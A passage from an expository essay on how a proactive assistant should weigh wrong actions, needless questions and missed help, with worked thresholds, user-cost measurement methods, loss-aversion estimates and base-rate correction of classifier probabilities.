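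Fallible answers also limit how cautious an agent should be when it has to do something, as Pathak and Krishna's robot does. The person the robot can ask names the wrong cause 5% of the time and gives no useful answer 15% of the time. If the extra penalty for a wrong repair rose from 10 units to 50, the ask–act threshold in their equations would rise from 0.59 to 0.87. No penalty could raise it above 0.94, because asking can also lead to a wrong repair.

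### Whose weight to use

A designer who can compute the thresholds for any w still has to choose a value for w. The obvious choice is the user's own weight, since she loses the time and bears the embarrassment of withdrawing an invitation. Two people can mind losing the same 20 minutes very differently, so measuring the lost time doesn't reveal that weight.

People also seem to weigh errors fairly sensibly when they choose between asking and acting. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) modelled when people ask a clarifying question and when they act despite being unsure. A model based on expected regret, which combines uncertainty with the costs of the available actions, explained their choices better than models that used only uncertainty or only costs. The paper also notes that some costs differ in kind, since an overlong answer wastes time but breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. A user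 could reasonably give a wrong invitation a weight of 5 and a needless question a weight of 1.

People may mispredict how much an error will bother them. In the two studies of *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains. When they gambled, the losses affected them less than they had predicted, because they explained losses away more readily than they had expected. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (2019) found something similar among clients of a British bank between 2008 and 2010, whose loss weight was about 2.2 for returns they anticipated and 1.2 for returns they had experienced. If the user similarly overestimates how much wrong bookings will bother her, her stated weight would set the act–silence threshold at 0.81 when 0.71 would suit her better.

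The weight a user puts on failures also leaves out their effects on other people. A colleague who receives a mistaken invitation loses time, and a user who doesn't mind such errors shouldn't be able to make the assistant ignore that loss.

These findings favour using the material cost alone, with w = 1, because minutes are easier to check than feelings and an inflated weight deprives the user of help. Suppose an assistant that cannot ask receives 100 messages a year from a user, each with a goal probability of 0.8. Acting on a message would save her 4 minutes on average. If the assistant gives wrong actions a weight of 5, it ignores all 100 messages and she loses 400 minutes a year. The errors she avoids would have bothered her less than she feared.

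But gamblers and investors are poor stand-ins for someone whose assistant has just sent a message in her name. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent acts, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct. A stock market loss doesn't raise the question of whether an agent should have acted. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* finds that much of people's loss aversion comes from a forecasting error, but still treats loss aversion as a legitimate part of their preferences.

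More measurement would not fully settle this. Economists face the same problem when people judge outcomes against a reference point, as German workers do with the official retirement age. Reck and Seibold (2026) show that which effects of a policy count towards welfare depends on whether judging outcomes this way is a bias or, in the words of their working paper, "a normative preference". Their formulas therefore require normative judgments as well as quantities that researchers can estimate.

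Another option is to start from the material cost and add the later consequences of a failure. A user who no longer trusts the assistant may check everything it does or switch it off, and so lose help she would have valued. That loss is real even if her annoyance fades within the hour. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a human study in which participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent went from behaving as they wished to misbehaving, and rose by only 1.27 points after the opposite change. One participant said that no major harm had resulted but that trust had declined anyway, because the agent had not handled things as requested.

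The time lost when an error leads a user to give up the assistant can be large enough to replace the psychological weight entirely. Suppose the assistant saves the user 10 minutes on each of 200 meetings a year, or 2,000 minutes. If a wrong booking makes her 4 percentage points more likely to stop using the assistant for a year, the expected later loss is 80 minutes. H, the total loss from a wrong booking, is then 20 + 80 = 100, the same as with a weight of 5 on wrong actions. If a needless question makes her 0.1 percentage points more likely to stop, it adds an expected loss of 2 minutes and raises the silence–ask threshold to 3/12, or 0.25. These probabilities are invented, but a company that runs an assistant could estimate them from its records.

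A fall on a trust scale does not show how many people stop using an assistant, though, and not all lost trust harms the user. If the assistant really is unreliable, she is better off relying on it less. The company's loss of a customer does not belong in a calculation of what is best for her. That calculation should count only the net value of the help she gives up, which is negative if the assistant was doing more harm than good. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that trust, engagement and acceptance need interpretation and should not automatically be treated as quantities to maximise.

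Adding later costs also makes it easy to count lost trust twice. When the user says a wrong booking is five times as bad as the time it wastes, she may already be counting the checking she will have to do afterwards. If the designer multiplies the 20 minutes by 5 and then adds the 80 for lost trust, H becomes 180. If he adds the 80 first and then multiplies by 5, H becomes 500. The act–silence threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.947 in the first case and 0.980 in the second, so an assistant that cannot ask would ignore messages it should act on. Wang and colleagues guard against a similar mistake by sorting losses into groups, such as task failure and wrong recipient, and counting each group only once. Tang and colleagues' utility has separate terms for long-term benefit and the cost of a wrong execution, and lost trust should go into only one of them.

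Material cost plus later consequences seems the best default. It counts the user's lasting losses but leaves out feelings that may not last, and a designer can check its estimates against what users later do. It also gives each failure its own cost, so nobody has to decide which failures a common weight applies to. The user should still be able to raise the costs that fall on her. If she still says she strongly minds wrong bookings after months of using the assistant, she is less likely to be mispredicting how much they will bother her.

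How much the choice of weight matters depends on the failure. If the assistant can ask and receives truthful answers, setting the weight on wrong actions too high does little harm. If the designer uses 5 when the right weight is 1, the user loses at most 0.8 minutes on any message, because the assistant asks when it could have acted. If the designer uses 1 when the right weight is 5, she can lose 4 weighted minutes. A designer in doubt should therefore choose the higher weight for wrong actions.

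For needless questions, by contrast, a weight that is wrong in either direction can hurt the user. If it is too high, the assistant stays silent on messages where asking would have gained her up to 2.6 minutes. If it is too low, the assistant asks questions that lose her up to 3.6 weighted minutes. Designers therefore have more reason to measure how much users mind questions than to argue over the exact weight of a wrong action.

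### Pricing a harm or forbidding it

However large w is, a big enough benefit can outweigh the risk of failure, which is acceptable for wasted minutes but not for every harm. Suppose the colleague's message has a file of salaries attached, and there is a 0.5% chance that the assistant's invitation would send the file to someone outside the company. A designer might count such a leak as 10,000 lost minutes, for an expected loss of 50. The assistant would then hold back an invitation that saves the user 10 minutes but send one that saves her 60. The people whose salaries are in the file could reasonably object that her convenience should not count in the decision.

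Tang and colleagues have the assistant leave an action out of the comparison, whatever its benefit, if the probability of a loss above a set severity exceeds a fixed limit. They treat actions the user has not authorised the same way. For interruptions, questions and privacy losses, they instead set separate budgets over time, and the assistant applies a penalty for using up each budget at a rate called a shadow price.

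In this scheme, permission is a record that changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws consent. The assistant cannot infer permission from the user's having accepted similar bookings before, even if that makes her consent very likely. It may still ask for permission, and it may always stay silent. Tang and colleagues suggest separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. A user could then let the assistant draft any invitation but send none outside the company.

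For a single action with fixed costs, a cap on the probability of a wrong action can set the same threshold as a weight on wrong actions. In the meeting example, a cap of 0.1% has the same effect as a weight of 50, because 1 − 1/(50 × 20) is 0.999. They give different thresholds when the benefit changes. If the assistant cannot ask, a weight of 50 gives an act–silence threshold of 0.99 when a wanted action gains 10 minutes, but only 0.5 when it gains 1,000. The cap keeps the threshold at 0.999 in both cases.

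A very large weight can also suppress useful questions. If a designer sets w to 50 to prevent rare disasters, and applies it to needless questions too, the silence–ask threshold rises to 50/59, or about 0.85. The assistant then stops asking about most of the meetings that the user wants.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about training neural networks, where engineers often add a requirement to the training objective as a penalty with a fixed coefficient. Three of their arguments also apply to assistants.

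A coefficient has no meaning by itself. Nobody can tell from a weight of 50 how often the assistant will leak a file, whereas a limit of one in a thousand sets the acceptable risk directly. In one example, engineers who wanted to remove half of a network's parameters had to solve the penalised problem seven times before they found a suitable coefficient.

Using a weight instead of a limit also makes it harder to hold people accountable for relaxing a requirement. Raising a limit on failures from one in a thousand to one in a hundred is visibly a relaxation, while lowering a weight from 50 to 5 can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that should never produce an unsafe response but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody proposed that trade.

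The remaining argument is mathematical. A cap on risk can select an option that no weight on risk would select. Suppose the assistant can stay silent, make a provisional booking worth 4 minutes with a 0.1% risk of a leak, or make a full booking worth 10 minutes with a 0.2% risk. If we subtract x minutes for each 0.1% of risk, the provisional booking is worth 4 − x and the full booking is worth 10 − 2x. The provisional booking beats silence only if x is below 4 and beats the full booking only if x is above 6, so the assistant never chooses it. A cap of 0.1% rules out the full booking and selects the provisional one.

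A cap is therefore better than a very large weight when no benefit to the user should justify the harm, for instance because someone else would suffer it. A cap is also better when nobody can credibly estimate the harm, or when others need to check that the assistant keeps to the limit. Weights suit harms that the user can recover from and would accept for a large enough gain, such as a wasted 20 minutes. Ramirez and colleagues agree, and recommend penalties or similar methods for preferences that can be traded off against one another.

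A limit on the probability of serious harm can be combined with a weight on that harm. Wang and colleagues let an agent go ahead only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both below fixed limits, and the loss from going ahead is no greater than the loss from declining. A harm unlikely enough to fall below the probability limit still needs a weight in the expected loss. Otherwise the assistant would treat a 0.09% risk of a leak as no risk.

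Tests so far suggest that caps often change little. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared two ways of scoring agents that use software tools. One subtracts a penalty for critical errors, and the other sets the whole score to zero if a critical-error condition is met. Choosing actions with perfect knowledge of the penalty-based score captured 91.5% of the improvement available under the stricter one. When Derner supplemented the expected-loss rule with a cap on the probability that an instruction was unsafe, the average loss changed by at most 0.004 units per instruction. The robot executed none of the unsafe test instructions with or without the cap, because the high loss assigned to unsafe execution already prevented it. A cap matters more when an unusually large benefit might outweigh that loss, but Derner's table uses fixed losses and contains no such case.

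A 0.1% cap on the chance of a severe loss is only as reliable as the assistant's estimate of that chance, and estimates of such small probabilities are hard to check. A cap on each action also does not limit the total risk. An assistant that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of a severe loss, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. To control the total, a designer also needs a limit for the whole period, like the budgets that Tang and colleagues set for interruptions and questions.

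## Measuring how much users mind each kind of error

The figures for the larger meeting (10 minutes gained by a wanted booking, 20 lost to a wrong one, 1 lost to a question) were not measured, so a designer who wants to use the thresholds has to find real figures. Only the ratios between the figures affect the thresholds, so they can be in minutes, money, points on a rating scale or good bookings, as long as they all use the same unit.

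Some methods measure an error's practical effect on the user, and others measure how she feels about it. A rating or a stated preference already includes any extra weight she puts on failures, so a designer who also multiplies it by w counts that weight twice.

### Timing the losses

The simplest method is to time users. B is the time people take to book a meeting by hand minus the time they need to check a booking the assistant has made. H is the time from when the user notices a wrong booking until she has withdrawn the invitation, written to the people who received it and restored whatever it displaced. Timing for q should continue until the user is back at her earlier work, because the click is usually the shortest part of answering a question.

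A monetary loss can be converted to time by dividing it by the value the user places on an hour. If she values an hour at $60 and a wrongly bought ticket has a $40 cancellation fee, the fee adds 40 minutes to H.

H should be the mean loss, which can be far from the typical loss. Suppose that 19 out of 20 wrong bookings take 10 minutes to put right, and the other takes 210 because a client travelled to the meeting. The mean is 20 minutes, but most people asked about "a wrong booking" would think of the 10-minute kind. Setting H to 10 instead of 20 would lower the ask–act threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. Short trials can also underestimate H, because a trial with 20 wrong bookings has a 36% chance of including none of the 210-minute kind.

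Timing doesn't require users to judge their own feelings, and another designer can repeat the measurement. But it misses any harm that takes no time.

### The cost of unrequested help

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, measured how people react to help they didn't request. In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation and either asking for help or being offered it unasked, by ChatGPT or a colleague. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence." Participants found ChatGPT's help more threatening when it was unrequested (2.70) than when they had asked for it (2.37), and they were less willing to accept it (4.91 against 5.43).

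A second experiment, with 571 participants, compared two kinds of unrequested help. The assistant either offered to work on the presentation and waited for consent, or delivered a finished draft. Threat averaged 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft. The difference between the offer and the draft was not statistically significant, so the experiment found no evidence that asking permission made the help less threatening.

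Suppose asking and acting both pose this threat to the user who might want the larger meeting booked, and she minds it as much as losing 1 minute. The silence–ask threshold then rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the act–silence threshold from 0.667 to 0.70. The ask–act threshold stays at 0.95, because asking instead of acting would not spare her the extra minute. An assistant for such a user should therefore stay silent more often.

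The effect was small, though. In the second experiment, the kind of help accounted for about 2% of the variation in threat. Participants also read a description instead of using an assistant. Harari and Amir chose the task because people expect others to judge them on it, and few people take as much pride in booking a meeting.

The wording of a question also affects how much users mind it. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses and had 20 people rate its help alongside that of three other systems. Participants preferred concrete information, such as when a bus would arrive, to generic questions about whether they needed help, which they often saw as needless interruptions. A designer should therefore measure q with the question the assistant will use. "Book Thursday at three?" probably bothers the user less than "Do you need help with this message?",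 which leaves her to work out what help is on offer.

Yang and colleagues also found that some participants wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for everyday ones. So B can vary considerably within one type of action, and an average over all products would suit neither the expensive ones nor the everyday ones.

### Rating imagined systems

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey that a team can run before building anything. Participants read about an application and then rate how acceptable they would find it at different combinations of *precision* (the share of the system's detections that are correct) and *recall* (the share of real events that it detects). False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall.

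Combining four levels of precision with four levels of recall, each ranging from 50% to 100%, makes 16 scenarios per application. The survey presents these levels as counts because research suggests people reason better about frequencies than about percentages. In one scenario, the participant has used her clothes dryer 10 times in three months. An electricity monitor correctly reported 8 uses and missed 2. It also reported dryer use twice when she was running something else.

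Fifty people took part, and some rated two versions of a burglar alarm that recognises household members. When a stranger enters alone, one version texts the owner and the other calls the police. From the ratings, Kay and colleagues estimated a weight between 0 and 1 for each application. A weight below 0.5 means people cared more about recall, and a weight above 0.5 means they cared more about precision.

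| Application | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |
| Alarm that texts the owner, same participants | 0.42 |
| Alarm that texts the owner, other participants | 0.30 |
| Alarm that texts the owner, both groups combined | 0.36 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| Tracker that locates colleagues at work | 0.49 |

People who rated both alarms minded false alarms more when the alarm would bring the police than when it would send a text. The difference was about 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.22, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. The two groups' weights for the texting alarm also differ by 0.12, although both groups rated the same alarm. Kay and colleagues consider these two estimates consistent, given their uncertainty. A survey of this size can show that people mind false alarms more with one response to an event than with another,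 but it can't give a weight accurate to two decimal places.

### Why a precision–recall weight is not a cost ratio

It is tempting to read 0.36 as meaning that a false alarm and a miss have costs in the ratio 36 to 64, and to compute a threshold from that. The weight doesn't mean this. In the version of the model that fitted best, acceptability depends on a weighted geometric mean of precision (P) and recall (R), where α is the weight:

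score = P^α × R^(1 − α)

In the dryer example with α = 0.5, precision and recall count equally. With 8 correct detections, 2 misses and 2 false alarms, the score is 0.80. One more false alarm lowers it to 0.763, and one more miss lowers it to 0.738. The miss lowers the score about 1.7 times as much as the false alarm, even though the weights are equal.

Now suppose the monitor already has 8 false alarms instead of 2. The score starts at 0.632. One more false alarm lowers it to 0.614 and one more miss to 0.572, so the miss now lowers the score about 3.2 times as much. For small changes, a false alarm counts αP/(1 − αP) times as much as a miss, which depends on the system's current precision. In an expected-utility calculation, the loss from a given kind of error stays the same however many have occurred. A wrong booking loses the user 20 minutes whether it is her first or her ninth, unless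 the designer has reason to think that errors get worse as they add up.

Precision also depends on how common the event is. A detector that finds 80% of meeting requests and wrongly flags 10% of other messages has a precision of 89% if half of the user's messages are requests, but only 47% if a tenth are. The detector is the same in both cases and the user minds each kind of error just as much, so the threshold should be the same too.

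The same kind of survey can still give a cost ratio if the designer analyses it differently. The scenarios state how many false alarms and misses occurred, so the designer can estimate how much each additional error of either kind lowers the rating. For a booking assistant, a miss is a wanted booking that wasn't made, so the drop in rating per miss measures B. If each wrong booking lowers the average rating by 0.4 points and each missed one by 0.2, H is twice B and the act–silence threshold is 0.667. This works only if each additional error of the same kind lowers the rating by roughly the same amount, which the designer can check in the data.

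People may also rate imagined systems more harshly than ones they use. In a second study, Kay and colleagues had 22 people rate weather forecasts they already used and then rate one of those forecasts at various imagined levels of accuracy. For the same accuracy, people rated the real forecasts higher, and differences in accuracy affected those ratings less. This may be partly because people stop using forecasts they can't accept. But the gambling and investment studies described earlier also found that people expect to mind losses more than they do, so designers have reason to suspect that survey ratings are too harsh.

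### Rating a working assistant

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested errors in a working program that did a task close to LookOut's. The program highlighted any sentence in an email that seemed to contain a meeting request. If the user clicked the highlight, a window let her add the meeting to her calendar, with the date and time filled in. If the program missed a request, she had to enter the date and time herself.

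Participants dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions. Each version handled 10 emails correctly, finding 5 requests and ignoring 5 other messages. One made 8 false alarms and 2 misses, and the other made 2 false alarms and 8 misses. Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, in line with what they describe as a common belief among practitioners.

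The 325 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the version with 8 false alarms to the version with 8 misses. They rated its accuracy 7.09 on an 11-point scale, against 5.75 for the other. Its acceptance score, an average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, was 5.65, against 5.12.

Six extra false alarms therefore bothered people less than six extra misses, which suggests that they mind a single false alarm less than a single miss. If so, the program should show a highlight at some probability below 0.5, but we can't tell from the experiment how far below.

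The result is even less useful for deciding when an assistant should send an invitation. A false alarm in this program was only a highlight, which the user could ignore. It neither added anything to her calendar nor notified a colleague. It was much more like a needless question than a wrong action, so the result bears on the silence–ask threshold. Kocielnik and colleagues explain the preference by how easily users could recover from a false alarm, and they limit their advice to systems in which the user makes the final decision. For something like cancer screening, they would consider how severe the consequences are.

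The counts also imply that the 20 emails included 7 genuine requests in the version with 2 misses and 13 in the version with 8 misses. People using the second version therefore had more meetings to arrange, which may explain part of their lower rating.

### Asking for a trade-off

A designer can also ask the user directly how many good bookings would make up for one bad one. *Inquiring about Loss Aversion of Achievement Value* used a similar method with school marks, dividing the gain a student wanted in one subject by the loss in another subject that it had to offset. For an assistant, three such questions are enough to set all three thresholds.

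| Question | Answer | Threshold | Larger meeting, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many good bookings make up for one wrong one? | k | Act–silence: k/(k + 1) | 2, so 0.667 |
| How many questions would you answer to prevent one wrong booking? | m | Ask–act: 1 − 1/m | 20, so 0.95 |
| How many needless questions would you accept to get one useful one? | n | Silence–ask: 1/(n + 1) | 9, so 0.10 |

The conversions are based on the user's break-even point. If two good bookings exactly make up for one bad one, she breaks even with an assistant that is right two times in three and benefits from one that is right more often. If she would answer up to 20 questions to prevent one wrong booking, she is equally satisfied with an assistant that asks about 20 meetings and one that books all 20 and gets one wrong.

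These calculations don't use minutes, and the answers already include w. To calculate w separately, the designer must time B, H and q. For wrong bookings, w = kB/H, so an answer of 10 good bookings for the larger meeting gives w = 10 × 10/20 = 5. The second question gives another estimate of w, mq/H.

The designer can also check the three answers against one another. As long as the user minds needless and useful questions equally, m should equal k × (n + 1). For the larger meeting, that is 2 × 10 = 20. A user who answers 10, 30 and 9 has contradicted herself, because the 10 and the 9 imply that she would put up with 100 questions to prevent a wrong booking, not 30. The designer can then explain that at 30 the assistant would book without asking whenever it was about 97% sure, and that at 100 it would need to be 99% sure. She may find it easier to choose between those thresholds than to come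 up with a number herself.

Most people have never thought about such trade-offs, and their answers will depend on the error they picture. The question should therefore describe a specific error, such as an invitation that went to six people and had to be withdrawn the next morning. Some users will say that no number of good bookings could make up for a certain mistake, such as sending a salary file to a client. Those answers help identify harms that need a cap instead of a weight.

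### Letting the user set the threshold

A slider lets the user set the threshold herself, as users of the MIT agents could, instead of answering questions. It takes little effort, adapts to each person and lets her respond to errors she has experienced. The designer can also calculate w from the setting. For the larger meeting, an act–silence threshold of 0.9 implies a w of 4.5.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave some participants a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with more false ones. In a first study, 87% of the participants with the slider moved it, and they reported feeling more in control than those without it (5.62 versus 4.67 on a seven-point scale).

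The experiment with the two versions then tested the slider. Among people who used the version with 8 misses, acceptance fell during the task by 0.17 points for the 18 who had seen the slider and by 0.81 for the 23 who had received no preparation, though both groups were small. More importantly, each person's version was chosen at random and didn't depend on what they did with the slider. The slider made people more tolerant of the program without giving them a better threshold, so a designer can't take users' satisfaction with a slider as evidence that they have set it well.

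Another reason for doubt is that wrong actions are easy to see, but a user may never learn of help she could have had. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a film recommender, where users notice the bad suggestions but not the good films it leaves out. A user who adjusts a slider after each visible mistake will tend to push it towards silence.

A user's slider setting also depends on how accurately the assistant estimates p. If the assistant reports 0.95 for messages where the true frequency is 0.8, she may reasonably raise the threshold to 0.99. Computing w from that setting would overstate how much she minds wrong bookings, because she raised the threshold only to correct for the assistant's overconfidence.

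Both problems shrink if the slider shows consequences instead of probabilities. For each position, the assistant could use last month's messages to show how many meetings it would have booked, how many of those she didn't want, and how many it would have left to her.

### Watching what users choose

People are not always good at explaining when they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues showed 15 pairs of imagined emails to each of 50 people who handle email at work. For each pair, participants chose the email they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. At the end, participants ranked these four features by how much each had mattered to their choices.

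On average, participants ranked urgency first, but overall it had no relation to which emails they chose. Only effort had a statistically significant effect. A rule based on participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four features equally and 61.3% for a rule derived from the choices themselves.

This finding mainly concerns B. If asked when they want help, users will probably mention deadlines, and a designer who relies on their answers will raise B for urgent messages when it should be higher for messages that take a lot of work. Horvitz's example, in which going without help is worse for a hurried user, may still be right, but it needs testing.

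The paper's title somewhat overstates the results. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in the rankings, with average positions of 2.06 and 2.18. The best rule was right less than four percentage points more often than the worst, and it probably looks more accurate than it is because Lai and colleagues derived it from the same set of choices. Those choices were also about imagined emails, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference and does not measure behaviour in a working inbox.

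Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the explanations they gave immediately after making a choice, but in 66% of their answers to the survey at the end. Designers can therefore best learn how bad a wrong booking was by asking users soon after it happens.

Records of real use don't rely on imagined cases. An assistant's log can show how long the user takes to answer a question, how often she reverses a booking, and whether she makes a booking herself when the assistant hasn't. But the log doesn't record her reasons. She may dismiss a question because she doesn't want the meeting or because the question came at a bad time. The log also covers only what the assistant has tried, so if the assistant always asks first, the log will contain no bookings made without asking.

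A designer learns more from a choice with real consequences. Suppose the assistant has asked a user whether to book each of 40 similar meetings, and she has said yes to 38. It can show her this record and offer to book such meetings without asking. If she agrees, she is treating a wrong booking as no worse than 20 questions. A user who turns down the same offer after saying yes to 39 out of 40 is treating a wrong booking as at least as bad as 40 questions. Neither user has to put a number on her feelings, but the inference assumes that she has looked at the record and expects it to continue.

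### What research on loss aversion suggests for w

A designer with no data on a particular user might start from the average person. Economists and psychologists have spent decades estimating *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* describes the usual method. Participants accept or reject gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, and the researcher looks for the point where they are indifferent. Someone who will risk $10 only for a chance to win at least $20 has a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.

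*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest analysis discussed here, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean loss-aversion coefficient was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Individuals vary much more widely than this range, and some give gains more weight than losses.

Other analyses give lower estimates. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, cites two of them alongside Brown and colleagues' result. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses and no ordering, which was not significantly different from no loss aversion. For purchases, Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory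 posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports that Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in 33 studies of brand choice. It also gives Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25.

The table applies each figure to wrong actions in the larger meeting. The silence–ask threshold is 0.10 throughout.

| Basis of the estimate | w | Act–silence | Ask–act |
|---|---|---|---|
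| Equal-sized gains and losses, no ordering | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.953 |
| 17 studies of money gambles | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.962 |
| Brand choice, basic model | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.966 |
| Brand choice, extended model | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.971 |
| 150 articles from several disciplines | 1.96 | 0.80 | 0.974 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate | 2.25 | 0.82 | 0.978 |

The dispute matters mainly for an assistant that can't ask, because it determines whether the assistant acts or stays silent on every message with a goal probability between about 0.68 and 0.82. If the assistant can ask, the dispute has little effect, since the ask–act threshold stays between 0.95 and 0.98.

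These figures may not apply to assistants, partly because the stakes are different. *RISK aversion in Italian forensic and non-forensic patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, which used the gambling task on patients, notes evidence of no loss aversion for small to moderate amounts. Twenty lost minutes is a small amount for most people, so w would be close to 1.

The earlier objection that gamblers are poor stand-ins for users, however, seems a good reason to expect a higher w for an invitation sent in the user's name. The user did not choose the risk her assistant took, and she may have to apologise to someone for the result. None of the studies above measured w for such an invitation.

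A loss-aversion coefficient also applies to losses in general, so it doesn't show which errors users weigh more heavily. The trade-off questions show this because users answer about each kind of error separately.

### A short procedure and a range for w

A designer could combine these methods for each type of action as follows:

1. Time B, H and q on a few real or staged cases. Use means, and add an allowance for rare, expensive errors that a short trial would miss.
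2. Ask the user the three trade-off questions about a specific error, if possible soon after she has experienced one. Note any error that she says nothing could make up for.
3. Compare m with k × (n + 1). If they are far apart, show her what each answer would make the assistant do and let her revise them.
4. Work out w from k and again from m, and keep both values.
5. Once the assistant has a record of accepted and rejected bookings, offer her the choice between automatic booking and being asked. If her choice contradicts the range, trust the choice more than the earlier answers.

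Suppose timing confirms the figures for the larger meeting, and the user answers 3 good bookings, 40 questions and 9 needless questions. The first answer gives a w of 3 × 10/20 = 1.5, and the second gives 40 × 1/20 = 2. The third matches the timed costs exactly, so she puts no extra weight on needless questions. The first and third answers together give an m of 30, which is close enough to 40 for guesses like these. Because people tend to overestimate how much losses will bother them, the designer should extend the range for w down to 1.

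That leaves a w between 1 and 2 for wrong actions. Given the estimates from gambles and purchases, this is also a sensible starting range for users who have answered no questions. Over this range, the act–silence threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.80 and the ask–act threshold from 0.95 to 0.975. If the assistant can ask, the best choice depends on w only for messages with a goal probability between 0.95 and 0.975. It should ask about those messages, since the user loses at most half a minute on each if her true weight is 1.

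For errors that other people will see, the designer should also try a w of 5, because the research gives no upper limit on w for these errors. As the previous section showed, this makes little difference if the assistant can ask. If it can't, the difference is large enough that the designer should ask the user more questions before choosing w.

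## Estimating the probability that the action is wanted

Timing users and asking them about trade-offs gives a designer B, H and q for each type of action. The assistant still has to estimate the goal probability for every message. If that estimate is wrong, the assistant will make bad decisions even with the right thresholds.

### Three probabilities in one number

When an assistant is "95% sure" about booking the larger meeting, the figure could refer to any of three probabilities. The first is that the user wants help with scheduling. The second is that, if she does, she wants this booking, with these people at this time. The third is that the assistant will make the booking correctly, without reserving the wrong room or inviting the wrong Anna.

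The user gets a booking she wants only if all three are true, so the assistant should compare the product of their probabilities with the thresholds. If each probability is 0.95, the product is 0.857, below the ask–act threshold of 0.95. Acting is then worth 5.7 minutes on average, and asking is worth 7.6. Three equal probabilities would each have to be at least 0.983 for the product to reach 0.95.

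Asking the user does not always remove all three doubts. If the assistant asks before preparing the invitation, it can still make a mistake after she says yes, so asking is worth only 6.7 minutes. Asking is worth the full 7.6 minutes if the assistant shows her the finished invitation and she would spot any error in it.

LookOut's classifier estimated only whether the user wanted help with scheduling. During use, it learned from whether she opened her calendar soon after reading a message. But someone who likes to arrange her own meetings also opens her calendar, so this doesn't show that she wants software to do it for her. LookOut worked out the date in a separate step, which could fail. In Horvitz's design, a wrong date did little harm because the user checked and saved the appointment herself, but there is no such check when an assistant sends the invitation.

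A test in *PRISM* supports estimating the probability that the user needs help separately from the probability that she would accept it. When the assistant considered only whether she would accept an offer, 46% of its offers were right, because people often accept useful suggestions that come at a bad time. When it considered only whether she needed help, 70% were right, and when it considered both, 75% were.

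### LookOut's classifier and the base rate

LookOut got its probability from a linear support vector machine, a program that gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. An equal split helps a program learn to tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't match how common each kind is.

Suppose only one in ten of the user's messages is relevant, and the classifier gives a message a probability of 0.9. The true probability follows in three steps:

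1. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9:1.
2. In the training set, the odds before reading any text were 1:1. The text must therefore have multiplied them by 9, which means that such text is nine times as common in relevant messages as in irrelevant ones.
3. In the user's inbox, the odds before reading any text are 1:9. Multiplying them by 9 gives 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Of 1,000 incoming messages, 100 are relevant and 900 are not. If 45% of the relevant messages and 5% of the others contain this kind of text, it appears in 45 relevant messages and 45 irrelevant ones, so a message containing it has a 50% chance of being relevant.

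In general, the corrected odds are the stated odds multiplied by the real starting odds and divided by the starting odds in training. For a classifier trained on equal numbers, this gives:

| Stated probability | If 1 message in 10 is relevant | If 1 in 20 is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

If one message in ten is relevant, an assistant that skips the correction will book the larger meeting when its stated probability is 0.95, even though the true probability is 0.68. Booking is then worth 0.4 minutes, and asking is worth 5.8. The assistant should ask only if the stated probability is at least 0.5, and act only if it is at least 0.994.

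Horvitz reports no such correction and no check of whether LookOut's probabilities matched observed frequencies. However, the program kept storing relevant and irrelevant messages as the user worked, so later training may have brought the mix closer to her real inbox. The correction also assumes that the training set and her inbox differ only in the proportions of relevant and irrelevant messages, not in what each kind of message looks like.

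Recent systems have similar problems. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small model that estimates from a user's computer activity whether she needs help. In the training data, 88% of the examples were labelled as needing help, compared with only about 34% in the data used to test the model's probabilities.

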